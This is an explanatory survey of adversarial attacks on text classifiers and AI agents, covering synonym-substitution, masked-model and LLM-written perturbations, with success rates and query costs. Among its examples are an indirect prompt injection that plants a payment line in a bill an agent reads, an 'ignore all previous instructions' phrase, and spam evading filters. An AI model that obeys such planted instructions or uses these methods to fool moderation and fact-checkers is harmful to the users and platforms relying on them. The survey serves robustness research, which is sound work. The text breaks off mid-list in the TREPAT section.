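# Context-aware adversarial text attacks written by large language models

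## What makes an attack on text context-aware?

An adversarial attack on text deliberately changes a piece of writing so that a model misjudges it, while a person reads it much as before. The usual targets are classifiers (models that sort text into categories), such as spam filters, social media moderation tools, fact-checking systems, and programs that rate reviews as positive or negative. AI agents, which read documents and act on what they find, are a newer target.

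Adversarial attacks on text predate large language models; by 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their emails to get past filters. Later attacks were mostly rule-based, meaning that they swapped characters or words by a fixed procedure, such as a synonym list or a set of typing errors. In the newest attacks, a large language model (the attacker model) writes the change, or perturbation, to fit the surrounding text and mislead the target model. Researchers call these attacks "context-aware", but use the term in several senses.

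Spammers already use language models this way. *AkiraBot*, a report by SentinelLABS, the security company SentinelOne's research arm, describes a bot that scraped text from small-business websites and had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, write each site its own pitch for a dubious search-ranking service. The bot targeted more than 400,000 sites from September 2024 onward and got its messages onto at least 80,000. SentinelLABS think the variety in the messages likely helped against spam filters. But the bot also defeated CAPTCHAs and disguised its network traffic, so it is hard to know how much the writing contributed.

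Propagandists are a more hypothetical case. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that a propagandist could use to make an automated fact-checker accept a false claim or reject a true one. Most published attacks are likewise written by testers who want to know how easily a classifier breaks. MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* describes a method in which a language model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. If they do but the classifier labels them differently, the tester has found a weak spot.

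### The formal definition

Let f be the target model, x a text and y its correct label. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example when four conditions hold:

- f(x) = y, so the target gets the original right;
- f(x′) ≠ y, so it gets the altered text wrong;
- x′ passes a meaning check against x;
- x′ passes a fluency check.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a film review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". BERT, a small language model trained here to judge sentiment, correctly labels the review negative. Changing "film" to "films" switches the label to positive, though any reader would still judge the review negative.

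Researchers implement the two checks differently. A common meaning check turns the original and altered texts into lists of numbers and requires the similarity between the lists to exceed a threshold. Bethany and colleagues use two such scores, have GPT-4o confirm that the core claim is unchanged, and have the smaller GPT-4o-mini judge fluency. All of these checks are stand-ins for validity, which requires that people still give the altered text its original label and meaning.

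Even a perfect check that meaning is preserved would not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the correct label. Whether a sentence looks suspicious also depends on where it appears. One that passes in a kindergartner's homework may stand out in an academic paper. Some readers, such as people who download a pirated document, know that someone has tampered with the text and will put up with odd wording as long as the content is there.

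### Why text is harder to perturb than images

Much of this framework comes from image recognition, where the attacker has an easier job. A picture is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift all of them by amounts too small to see. The natural aim is to find the nearest x′ that changes the label. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) writes this as minimising the distance ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

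Both parts of that method are hard to apply to text. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or two sentences. And the standard way to find the minimum is to follow a gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input most increases the model's error. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attack can replace "film" with "movie" but can't move it a hundredth of the way there.

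Language models represent words as points in a numerical space, where an attacker can compute a gradient. *Semantic Stealth* (Roa, Mahbub and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works poorly. Some points in the space correspond to no word, the nearest real word may lie in another direction, and a short step can still change the meaning a lot. Attacks that follow the gradient without further constraints therefore tend to produce gibberish, which is easy to detect, both for a person and for a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.

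Two different images can look identical, but two different strings of text never do, as Morris and colleagues point out, so an attack on text has to rely on changes that readers can see but don't mind. Even very small edits can fail that test. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" keeps the line grammatical and most of its letters in place, but changes its meaning. The attacker uses context to tell which visible changes readers will accept.

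### Three meanings of "context"

In the narrowest sense, context means the words around an edited word, or sentence context. A synonym list offers the same replacements for "great" wherever it appears, which is how an attack that Morris and colleagues examined turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction". *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead hides the word and fills the gap with a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. In "The movie is fantastic", the replacement for "fantastic" might be "amazing". The attack keeps only candidates that the model rates as probable enough in that gap. *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator* (2024) also uses "context" to mean the sentence around a substituted word.

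Document context matters when the attacker adds a passage to a document without changing the original text. If a review complains that a film's second hour drags, an added sentence about that hour's pacing fits better than unrelated praise. Roa and colleagues had language models write such additions to film reviews. Without seeing the review, a model mostly produced meaningless strings or repeated the same few positive words. When given the review, it wrote coherent sentences on the right subject, but these were not much better at keeping the review's original sentiment.

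In the broadest usage, context means the job and behavior of the system that reads the text. This can be called task context. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to open the bill to learn the amount and the account. An attacker who can tamper with the bill adds a line that presents a second payment as a service charge. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that an agent reads. It is hard to catch because the agent's job is to pay what the bill lists, whereas a blunt order to ignore all previous instructions would look out of place in any bill.

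Attacks on classifiers can also use task context. In *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), one language model identifies why the target classifier labelled a message as spam, and another rewrites the message to address those reasons. The rewrite has to suit how the classifier labels messages as well as the surrounding text.

The formal definition needs some changes for agents, since a tampered bill has no label to flip. The correct action replaces y, and the attack succeeds if the agent does something materially different. The requirement that the text keep its meaning no longer applies, because adding a charge to a bill changes what it means. The user's request stays fixed instead.

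Papers do not always distinguish these usages. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack as context-aware across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. In the implementation described, the replacement words come from WordNet, a dictionary database, and the lookup collects synonyms for every sense of a word, regardless of the sentence it appears in. Context enters afterwards, through a penalty on rewrites that drift too far from the original. Because the synonyms are proposed without using context, it is doubtful that the method is context-aware in even the narrowest sense. The information available to the program when it writes a change is therefore a better guide than the attack's label.

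### What the attacker sees

An attacker with the target's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate how each word affects the verdict. Waghela and colleagues need this access because they use gradients to choose which words to change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves the term "white-box" for attacks that assume full knowledge of a system, including its training data. Few real attackers know that much. Researchers study this case mainly to test how a system performs against the worst possible adversary.

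With score access, the attacker can submit texts and see the target's probabilities. Suppose a filter rates a message 97% likely to be spam, and one edit lowers this to 71%. The label is still "spam", but the attacker knows that the edit helped and keeps it. With label-only access, the attacker sees "spam" both times and learns very little.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *LBA* that most commercial services do not return scores, so label-only access is the realistic case for them. Sultana and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only labels and may not know which model is behind the service. The fact-checkers that Bethany and colleagues target are harder still to attack, because they search for evidence and then weigh it, and the attacker sees only a final true-or-false verdict, which does not show which stage went wrong. The attacker does have one advantage, since someone spreading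 a false claim usually knows that it is false.

An attacker can still use an attack that needs scores against a target whose scores are hidden, by running it on a surrogate model whose scores are available. The attack transfers if a text that misleads the surrogate also misleads the target.

The standard names for these levels of access are inconsistent. Roa and colleagues call score access "grey-box", while other researchers with the same access call their attacks "black-box". NIST also counts queries that return either labels or confidences as black-box. "Score access" and "label-only access" are clearer terms.

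### What a query costs

Every text that the attacker submits to the target is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker can make. Guo and colleagues define the attack as finding the best x′ that fools the target within a budget of η queries. Queries cost money, since commercial services charge per call, and they risk exposing the attacker, because hundreds of nearly identical messages from one source are easy to notice. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, by Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, also treats heavy querying as a weakness of existing attacks.

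The numbers can be large. Guo and colleagues set their budgets by the average number of queries that TextFooler, a synonym attack from 2020 that relies on score access, needs per text:

| Texts | Average length in words | TextFooler's average queries | Budgets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 110 | 50, 100, 150 |
| News items (AG) | 43 | 255 | 100, 200, 300 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 406 | 200, 400, 600 |
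| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 733 | 400, 700, 1,000 |

Attacks written by language models make far fewer queries, but each attempt costs more to write. Bethany and colleagues use GPT-4o as the attacker, allowing ten queries and spending $0.30 to $0.50 per claim. Sultana and colleagues, also using GPT-4o, allow up to eight rounds of revision and report costs of $0.070 per text for their full method and $0.015 for a lighter one. At Sultana and colleagues' rates, a million spam messages would cost between $15,000 and $70,000. That is a lot for a spammer who sends everyone the same pitch, but the cost per text is perhaps acceptable to someone promoting a few hundred claims.

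### Attack success rate

For classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 180 of 200 texts correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 90 of those 180. The success rate is 90 out of 180, or 50%. The other 20 texts don't count because the classifier got them wrong before the attack.

Some papers instead report the target's accuracy after the attack, which falls from 90% to 45% in the example. The success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy. Waghela and colleagues report that their attack reduced a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 6.7%, which works out to a success rate of about 93%.

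A success rate means little without knowing how many queries the attack was allowed. Against BERT on short film reviews, Guo and colleagues measured success rates for TextFooler of 14% at 50 queries, 52% at 100 and 73% at 150. The label-only attacks in the same comparison reached 91% with just 50 queries, even though they see only the predicted label. They start by swapping words at random until the label flips, which is quick, but they ended up changing between 14% and 31% of the words, compared with 11% for TextFooler. Success rates also depend on how strictly the attack's changes are checked for preserved meaning, since a lax check lets more flips count as successes.

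For agents, the attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Trials in which the agent makes some other mistake don't count. Weng and colleagues built 40 tasks, attacked each in eight ways, and found a rate of 28.8% with no defence in place, or about 92 of the 320 trials.

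## How did earlier attacks choose their changes?

To mislead a classifier by editing a text, an attacker must decide which words to change and what to write instead. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used fixed rules for both decisions in TextFooler, the attack they presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. Many later researchers compare their own attacks with TextFooler, and several reuse parts of it.

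### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler deletes each word of the text in turn and uses its score access to record how far the target's probability for the correct label falls. Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the target gives to the correct label Y on text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the label survives the deletion, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion switches the label to some other label Z, the attack adds the rise in Z's probability:

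I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A slow but charming film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The attack might find the following:

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.30 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.07 |

Without "charming" the label flips, and the probability of "negative" rises from 0.10 to 0.70. (With only two labels the rise always equals the fall, so a flip simply doubles the score.) The attack leaves "a" and "but" alone, because replacing very common words tends to wreck the grammar. It starts with "charming" and looks for a replacement as follows:

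1. Take up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, which represent words as points in space. Keep those with a similarity above 0.7.
2. Drop any that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and drop it if a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, rates the new sentence as too far from the original.
4. Submit the rest to the target. If any of them flips the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, and move on to the next word.

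Ordinary word vectors place "good" close to "bad" because the two words appear in similar sentences. TextFooler instead uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. In the example, "cute" might lower the probability to 0.58 and "flick" might then lower it to 0.45, giving "A slow but cute flick" a negative label.

This procedure cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words. On the long reviews in the IMDB dataset, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed. An older convolutional network misclassified every attacked IMDB review.

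Much of this comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the short reviews right. But the ranking takes one query per word before the attack replaces anything. In their experiments, TextFooler made 166 queries per short review and 1,134 per IMDB review, well above the averages that Guo and colleagues later used to set their query budgets.

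### Filling the gap with a masked language model

TextFooler's sentence check can reject a bad replacement, but the candidates come from a list that is the same for every sentence. In 2020, four groups of researchers instead used a masked language model, BERT or its close relative RoBERTa, to propose candidates based on the sentence. The standard version of BERT has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and ChatGPT came out two years later. Context-aware attacks are therefore older than the large language models that now write them.

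*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept TextFooler's two stages. It ranks words by replacing each one with a blank instead of deleting it. To replace a word, it runs BERT on the whole sentence, with the word still in place, and takes the most probable predictions for that position. If the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit as well as "cat". Leaving "cat" visible keeps the predictions closer to the original meaning. It also saves time, since a single pass through BERT yields candidates for every position.

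BERT-Attack reduced the target model's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler's 13.6%. It improved more on efficiency, using 454 queries per review instead of TextFooler's 1,134 and changing 4.4% of the words instead of 6.1%.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hid the word completely and also let BERT add new words. Their attack has four modes: replace a word, insert one beside it, do whichever of the two works better, or do both. Replacement alone fooled BERT less often than TextFooler did on six of their seven datasets. They suspect this is because the target was itself a BERT model with some further training, so the words BERT predicts may not affect it much.

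On IMDB, replacing words left the target with 46% accuracy, and inserting words afterwards lowered it to 16%. Insertion also kept the sentence encoder's similarity scores high, because every original word was still there or had a close substitute. But human readers rated the texts with insertions as less natural than those with replacements alone.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, tried to combine the benefits of hiding the word and showing it. Given "I love this movie" with "love" hidden, BERT may well suggest "hate". So they gave BERT the original sentence alongside the copy with the word hidden, so that the input still included the word being replaced. They then filtered the suggestions with the same kind of synonym vectors that TextFooler uses. The attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 9.5% on IMDB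 and 10.7% on short film reviews. The paper reports success rates above 90% for every model and dataset, but these two accuracies correspond to success rates of just under 90% and about 88%.

CLARE is the name that a different group, Li and colleagues, gave to the gap-filling attack described earlier. It can edit a text in three ways:

- **Replace** hides one word and fills the gap.
- **Insert** opens a gap between two words and fills it, turning "I recommend" into "I highly recommend".
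- **Merge** hides two neighbouring words and fills the gap with one, which can turn "New York" into "York".

For each edit, let x̃ be the text with the gap and x̃_z the text with the word z in the gap. The attack allows only candidates from the set

{ z : p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ }

where p is the masked model's probability for z, sim is the sentence encoder's similarity score, and k and ℓ are thresholds. From this set it picks the z that gives the correct label the lowest probability. A text of n words has up to 3n possible edits. CLARE keeps the best one at each position and applies them in order of strength until the label flips.

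TextFooler and BERT-Attack rank words by how much the target model's output changes when each one is removed, before selecting a replacement. CLARE works out a possible edit at each position first, then ranks the edits. On news items from the AG dataset, a version of CLARE that could only replace words succeeded 66.7% of the time, against 63.4% for BERT-Attack, with slightly fewer changes. The full version succeeded 79.1% of the time.

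Each paper includes TextFooler as a baseline, so their results against BERT can be compared. The rates for CLARE are as published, and the others are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

| Attack | Texts | Success rate | TextFooler in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 87% | 85% |
| BAE, replacement only | IMDB | 46% | 62% |
| BAE, replacement then insertion | IMDB | 81% | 62% |
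| Maheshwary and colleagues | IMDB | 90% | 85% |
| CLARE | Yelp | 80% | 77% |
| CLARE | AG | 79% | 56% |

TextFooler's success rate on IMDB is 85% in two of these papers and 62% in another, so attacks can only be compared within a paper. Even within a paper, most of the contextual attacks beat TextFooler by only a few points, so there would be little reason to use context if the only aim were to flip labels.

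Attacks that use context produce text that reads better. In the AG experiment, TextFooler's texts had an average perplexity of 331, against 86 for CLARE's and 63 for the originals. One news item described a network that a chipmaker was building "to deliver live television". TextFooler's version reads "consolidation to doing viva television", while CLARE's only changes "live" to "cable" and "the chipmaker" to the company's name. When crowd workers compared 300 pairs of attacked news items for fluency and grammar, they preferred CLARE's version in 42% of their answers and TextFooler's in 9%, and had no preference in the rest.

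Li and colleagues also tested TextFooler with an extra filter, which used the small language model GPT-2 to discard words that did not suit the sentence. TextFooler's success rate fell from 77% to 34% on Yelp and from 56% to 23% on AG, so more than half of its successes seem to have depended on words that don't fit. The same trade-off appeared in CLARE, where removing the probability threshold k raised the success rate on AG from 79% to 96% but nearly doubled the perplexity of the texts.

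### Wrong senses and opposite meanings

Synonym lists and masked models fail in different ways. A synonym list doesn't take into account which sense of a word the sentence uses. TextFooler changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money", since showing and testifying are both ways of giving evidence. Maheshwary and colleagues found that it had also changed "a portrait of grace" to "a spitting of grace", presumably because of the phrase "spitting image".

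The part-of-speech filter catches some grammatical errors but misses many. Jin and colleagues give the example of "biking", which can be a noun or a verb. TextFooler replaced it with "motorcycle", producing a sentence in which a man "is motorcycle". Errors also accumulate when the attack has to change several words. Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler on the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises" and got "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

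A masked model rarely writes anything like that, because it picks words that people use in such a gap. But opposites fit the same gaps. In "the food was good", the word "bad" is as grammatical and plausible as "great". BERT-Attack removes antonyms with a dictionary, but only when the task is to judge sentiment, and Li and colleagues concede that some antonyms and irrelevant words still get through. BAE relies on the sentence encoder to detect changes in meaning, but the encoder often misses them.

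Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, show both kinds of fault in a single film review. The original says that viewers who can sit through the slow parts will "be rewarded with some fine acting". TextFooler changes this to "be recompense with some wondrous acting", which keeps the sentiment but is ungrammatical. BAE changes it to "be rewarded with some bad acting", which is grammatical but reverses the sentiment.

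Both edits flipped BERT's label from positive to negative, and both count as successful attacks. But a reader would probably call the BAE version negative too. If so, the edit changed the correct label from positive to negative, and BERT classified the new text correctly.

BAE made other errors of this kind on IMDB reviews. It changed "this silly film" to "this wonderful film", and the title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" to "Stupid Teenagers I Died". Wang and colleagues blame the second error on attacks that treat a name as separate words, any of which they may replace. Masked models can also make grammatical errors, as when BAE changed "I love sci-fi" to "Me enjoys sci-fi". To avoid such errors, Wang and colleagues asked a large language model for the synonyms.

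Some changes that are harmless in one task can change the right answer in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" doesn't affect whether a review is positive, but it can matter when a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Insertions carry a similar risk. In one of CLARE's examples, a woman tries out a spell, "but nothing happened", and the attack changes this to "but nothing unexpected happened". The new sentence is fluent, but it leaves open whether the spell worked.

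Li and colleagues asked three judges to label texts before and after BERT-Attack had changed them. The judges' accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB, and from 90% to 70% on sentence pairs, where a single word can determine the correct label.

### Searching with labels alone

All the attacks above need scores. With label-only access, deleting one word usually doesn't change the label, so TextFooler's formula can't rank words by importance. Researchers are still developing rule-based searches for this case, and two appeared in 2026.

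*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, March 2026) searches for the words that keep the label from changing. It holds a small set of words S fixed and randomly disturbs the rest of the text. The share of disturbed versions that keep their original label is the set's retention precision, p_S. If p_S is high, the target model is relying mainly on the words in S, so those are the ones to attack. In a short film review that mentions a "great character interaction", keeping "great" alone did not preserve the label often enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. TextFooler can miss combinations like this because it scores words one at a time.

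Every disturbed version uses a query, so the attack can't measure every set properly. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must find which of several slot machines pays best without wasting too many coins. It starts with single words, concentrates its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and adds a word to the best set until p_S appears to reach 85%. This search may use up to 80% of the query budget. The attack uses the remaining queries to replace the chosen words with neighbours from the same kind of synonym vectors that TextFooler uses.

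The method has a statistical guarantee, but the experiments used loose settings. A set qualifies if there is at least a 15% chance that its true precision reaches the threshold. A much stricter test would probably need more queries than the experiments allowed.

Limited to 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of short film reviews, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven other label-only attacks. Its success rate was only 9.7% on Yelp reviews, which are about seven times as long. Liang and colleagues also attacked small versions of more recent language models. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba that they had trained further on each task, the success rates were 32.1% on short film reviews and 3.9% on Yelp.

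Their most striking figure is a 93.5% success rate against the same model without the extra training, on the task of sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics. But that model put only 23.7% of the questions in the right category before any attack, so it is not surprising that its few correct answers were easy to change.

It is also unclear how much the search for pivot words contributes. When Liang and colleagues picked the words at random instead, the success rate against an older type of network fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on short film reviews, and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. The search helped, but only a little for a step that can take most of the budget.

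LBA, which Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, first makes random swaps until the label flips, then tries to bring the text back towards the original without losing the flip. It keeps returning to the words it has changed, whereas most attacks of this kind settle on a replacement for one word at a time and never revisit it, so an early bad choice stays in the text.

At each step it picks one of those words at random, tries another synonym, and gives the new text x′ a score:

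π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x)

Here A is higher if changes at that position have often flipped the label so far, and Q measures the quality of the text. Half the weight in Q goes to undoing changes, a quarter to similarity of meaning, and the rest to grammar and perplexity. The attack sets the odds of accepting the new version by comparing this score with that of the current text, with a correction for how far each has drifted in meaning. It sometimes accepts a worse text, which helps it avoid getting stuck. This is a form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for exploring a space too large to search in full. LBA queries the target only after accepting a candidate, so rejected candidates don't use up any of the query budget.

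LBA changes fewer words than the label-only attacks in the same comparison, but it flips no more labels, because Guo and colleagues gave all the attacks the same starting texts. Against BERT, with 50 queries per short film review, LBA changed 14% of the words and the next best attack changed 22%. The gap was wider on IMDB with 400 queries, where LBA changed 4% and its closest rival changed 14%. Against a small version of GPT-4o, LBA succeeded on 72% of short film reviews with 50 queries and 51% of Yelp reviews with 200, but changed about a fifth of the words in each case.

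LBA uses context only in its score. Its candidates still come from synonym sets, which often produce substitutions that don't fit. In one restaurant review, "top notch" service became "top buttocks". Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers judge the sentiment of 50 attacked texts from each of two datasets. The volunteers gave the original label 91% of the time on IMDB, but only 70% of the time on the dataset of shorter film reviews, where fewer untouched words remain to make the meaning clear.

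## How does a prompted language model write a perturbation?

A large language model can process the whole sentence before it suggests a new word, so it should avoid substitutions that don't fit the context, such as "top buttocks". In the simplest attacks, the language model only proposes changes. A fixed program tests them on the target and selects which to keep, without passing the target's responses back to the language model. These attacks differ mainly in how much the language model writes at a time, from a single word to a full rewrite.

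### Synonyms for a word in its sentence

LLM-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, changes only how the older method finds replacement words. It still ranks words by importance as BERT-Attack does, so it needs access to the target model's scores and one query per word. It then takes the words in order of importance, sends the language model the sentence, and asks for 15 synonyms that would preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar.

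The program checks each suggestion against a strict set of rules:

- It skips names of people, places and companies, which a separate tool picks out. Wang and colleagues added this rule because of edits like "Stupid Teenagers I Died".
- It leaves pronouns alone, which rules out "Me enjoys sci-fi".
- It changes no word twice, and at most 40% of the words in a text.
- The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one and close to it in a set of word vectors.
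- A sentence encoder must give the new sentence a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. This also catches replies in which the language model adds comments to its list of synonyms.

The attacker model was ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese chat model from 2023, and the target was BERT. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 reviews from each of three datasets. They ran TextFooler and BAE (in its replacement mode) twice, first under their original rules and then under the strict rules above. The success rates were:

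| Attack | Short film reviews (MR) | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original rules | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, strict rules | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original rules | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, strict rules | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

The strict rules reduce BAE's success more than TextFooler's, probably because TextFooler already limited the distance between word vectors. Under equal rules, on all three datasets, LLM-Attack's synonyms from a language model flip labels more often than BAE's masked-model predictions but less often than TextFooler's lists of neighbouring words. TextFooler may benefit from having up to 50 candidates per word.

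The language model's advantage is that its results read better. Two people judged successful examples that each attack produced under the strict rules. An example counted as valid if the judge gave it the correct label, and as suspicious if the judge thought a computer had altered it. The last column of the table below combines these ratings with the success rates on IMDB.

| Attack | Valid | Suspicious | Success on IMDB | Success without suspicion |
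|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 56.5% | 76.0% | 33% |
| BAE | 77.2% | 39.1% | 36.4% | 22% |
| LLM-Attack | 89.1% | 13.0% | 53.7% | 47% |

The judges gave the correct label to 90.2% of the original reviews, so LLM-Attack's changes cost only about one percentage point of validity.

The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of examples that did not look suspicious. For TextFooler this is 0.760 × (1 − 0.565), or about 33%. TextFooler is the best attack if only the label matters, but LLM-Attack is the best if the text must also avoid looking suspicious to a reader.

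This calculation is only an illustration. Wang and colleagues do not split the ratings by dataset and may have pooled all three, so the ratings may not describe IMDB reviews specifically. Applying the same ratings to the other two datasets gives the same order, with LLM-Attack at 22% on short film reviews and 37% on Yelp. The sample also seems small, since every percentage in the ratings corresponds to a whole number out of 92, which would fit two people judging 46 texts per attack. There is no suspicion rating for the original reviews, so it's unclear how often the judges would have suspected an unaltered text.

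LLM-Attack's output can still be odd. In the review with the line that viewers will "be rewarded with some fine acting", it changed "rewarded" to "advantaged", which few people would write. The change keeps the sentiment and the grammar, and both judges preferred it to TextFooler's "recompense" and BAE's "bad acting".

### Asking a model to fool itself

LLM-Attack uses the language model as a thesaurus. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, gave it much more of the work. Their attack, PromptAttack, asks a chat model to rewrite a text so that the same model will misclassify it. The prompt has three parts:

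1. **The original input** gives the text and its correct label.
2. **The attack objective** asks for a new version that keeps the meaning but that the model would label differently.
3. **The attack guidance** gives one of nine instructions for editing the text.

The nine instructions cover three levels of perturbation:

| Level | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Character | Misspell up to two words; change up to two letters; add up to two stray characters at the end |
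| Word | Replace up to two words with synonyms; delete up to two unimportant words; add up to two neutral words |
| Sentence | Add a meaningless username at the end; paraphrase; change the sentence structure |

The strongest version of the attack tries all nine. If several of the results flip the label, the program keeps the one most similar to the original. The prompt can also include five examples of the requested edit.

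A fidelity filter then rejects rewrites that have changed too much. Let x be the original and x̃ the rewrite. The filter returns

g(x, x̃) = x̃ if h_word(x, x̃) ≤ τ₁ and h_bert(x, x̃) ≥ τ₂, and x otherwise.

Here h_word is the share of words that changed, and h_bert is BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. A small language model first turns every word of both texts into a vector. BERTScore then matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities, once from the original to the rewrite (p) and once in the other direction (q). It combines the averages as 2pq/(p + q).

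If a rewrite fails either test, the filter restores the original text and the attack counts as a failure. For character and word edits, τ₁ is 15%, so a two-word edit can pass only in a sentence of at least 14 words. Sentence-level edits have no such limit. The BERTScore threshold τ₂ is between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on the task, but Sultana and colleagues point out that sentences with opposite meanings can also get high scores.

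Xu and colleagues tested the attack on sentiment, on duplicate questions, and on inference tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, PromptAttack with examples succeeded 48.3% of the time on average, and 75.2% on sentiment. AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial texts that other researchers had made by attacking BERT and similar models, succeeded against the same model 25.5% of the time.

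Without examples in the prompt, PromptAttack succeeded 50.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and 63.2% against the 13B version. Adding examples lowered the rate for the 7B model to 40.1%. The examples used an arrow to separate the original sentence from the edited one, and the model copied the arrow into its own sentences, which the filter rejected.

Much of PromptAttack's success comes from trying nine different instructions. With examples in the prompt, the most successful single instruction against GPT-3.5 was to change the sentence structure, which succeeded 17.0% of the time on average. Changing up to two letters succeeded 16.6% of the time. Replacing words with synonyms, the edit closest to LLM-Attack's, succeeded least often, at 6.8%.

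Several of the successful edits don't depend on context. A random username, for example, is equally irrelevant to any sentence. For one negative review, GPT-3.5 changed its answer to "positive" when "this just felt like it did" became "this just simply felt like it did". In another case, adding a smiley was enough. GPT-3.5 also ran at its default settings, where its answers can vary between runs. Over nine tries, some answers may therefore have changed by chance rather than because of the edits.

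The quality of the model that writes an adversarial text seems to matter more than whether that model is also the target. In the paper's transfer tests, texts that GPT-3.5 wrote to fool itself also fooled Llama 2 7B 64.9% of the time and the 13B version 73.8% of the time. Both rates are higher than those the Llama models achieved against themselves. Texts by Llama 2 7B fooled GPT-3.5 only 38.2% of the time.

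PromptAttack rarely succeeded in a later test by a rival team. In November 2025, Sultana and colleagues ran it against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024, on five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Its highest success rate was 1.15% against GPT-4o and 1.14% against Llama-3-70B. Seven of the ten results were zero, and each of the other three seems to come from a single text.

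Sultana and colleagues tested PromptAttack with examples and all nine instructions, and they removed both parts of the fidelity filter, so their settings did not put it at a disadvantage. The fair comparison is therefore with PromptAttack's unfiltered success rate of 59.2% against GPT-3.5.

Sultana and colleagues conclude that newer models are much harder to mislead with small, unguided changes. That is probably part of the explanation, but the tasks changed too. Many of the original sentences were film reviews with mixed or mild opinions, where one extra word might change the classification. The later test used texts that the models usually classified correctly, such as severely toxic comments, blatantly false political claims, and obvious scams that would still be obvious with two letters changed. Rerunning the original tasks on the newer models would have separated the two explanations.

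The newer models were still vulnerable to other attacks. On the same texts, Sultana and colleagues had far more success with their own attacks, in which the language model can revise its failed attempts.

### Breaking rewrites into small edits

PromptAttack needs a target that can write, but a content filter on a social network only gives a verdict. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, therefore used one model to write and attacked another. They also noticed that full rewrites change far more than they need to, since changing one word is sometimes enough to flip a label. Their attack, TREPAT, breaks the rewrites into small edits and looks for a combination that works:

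1. Split the text into sentences, and split long sentences into phrases of at least 60 characters. (With shorter pieces, the language model tended to lose the meaning.)
2. Ask a language model for five rewrites of each piece.
3. Compare each rewrite with the original and list the differences as separate edits.
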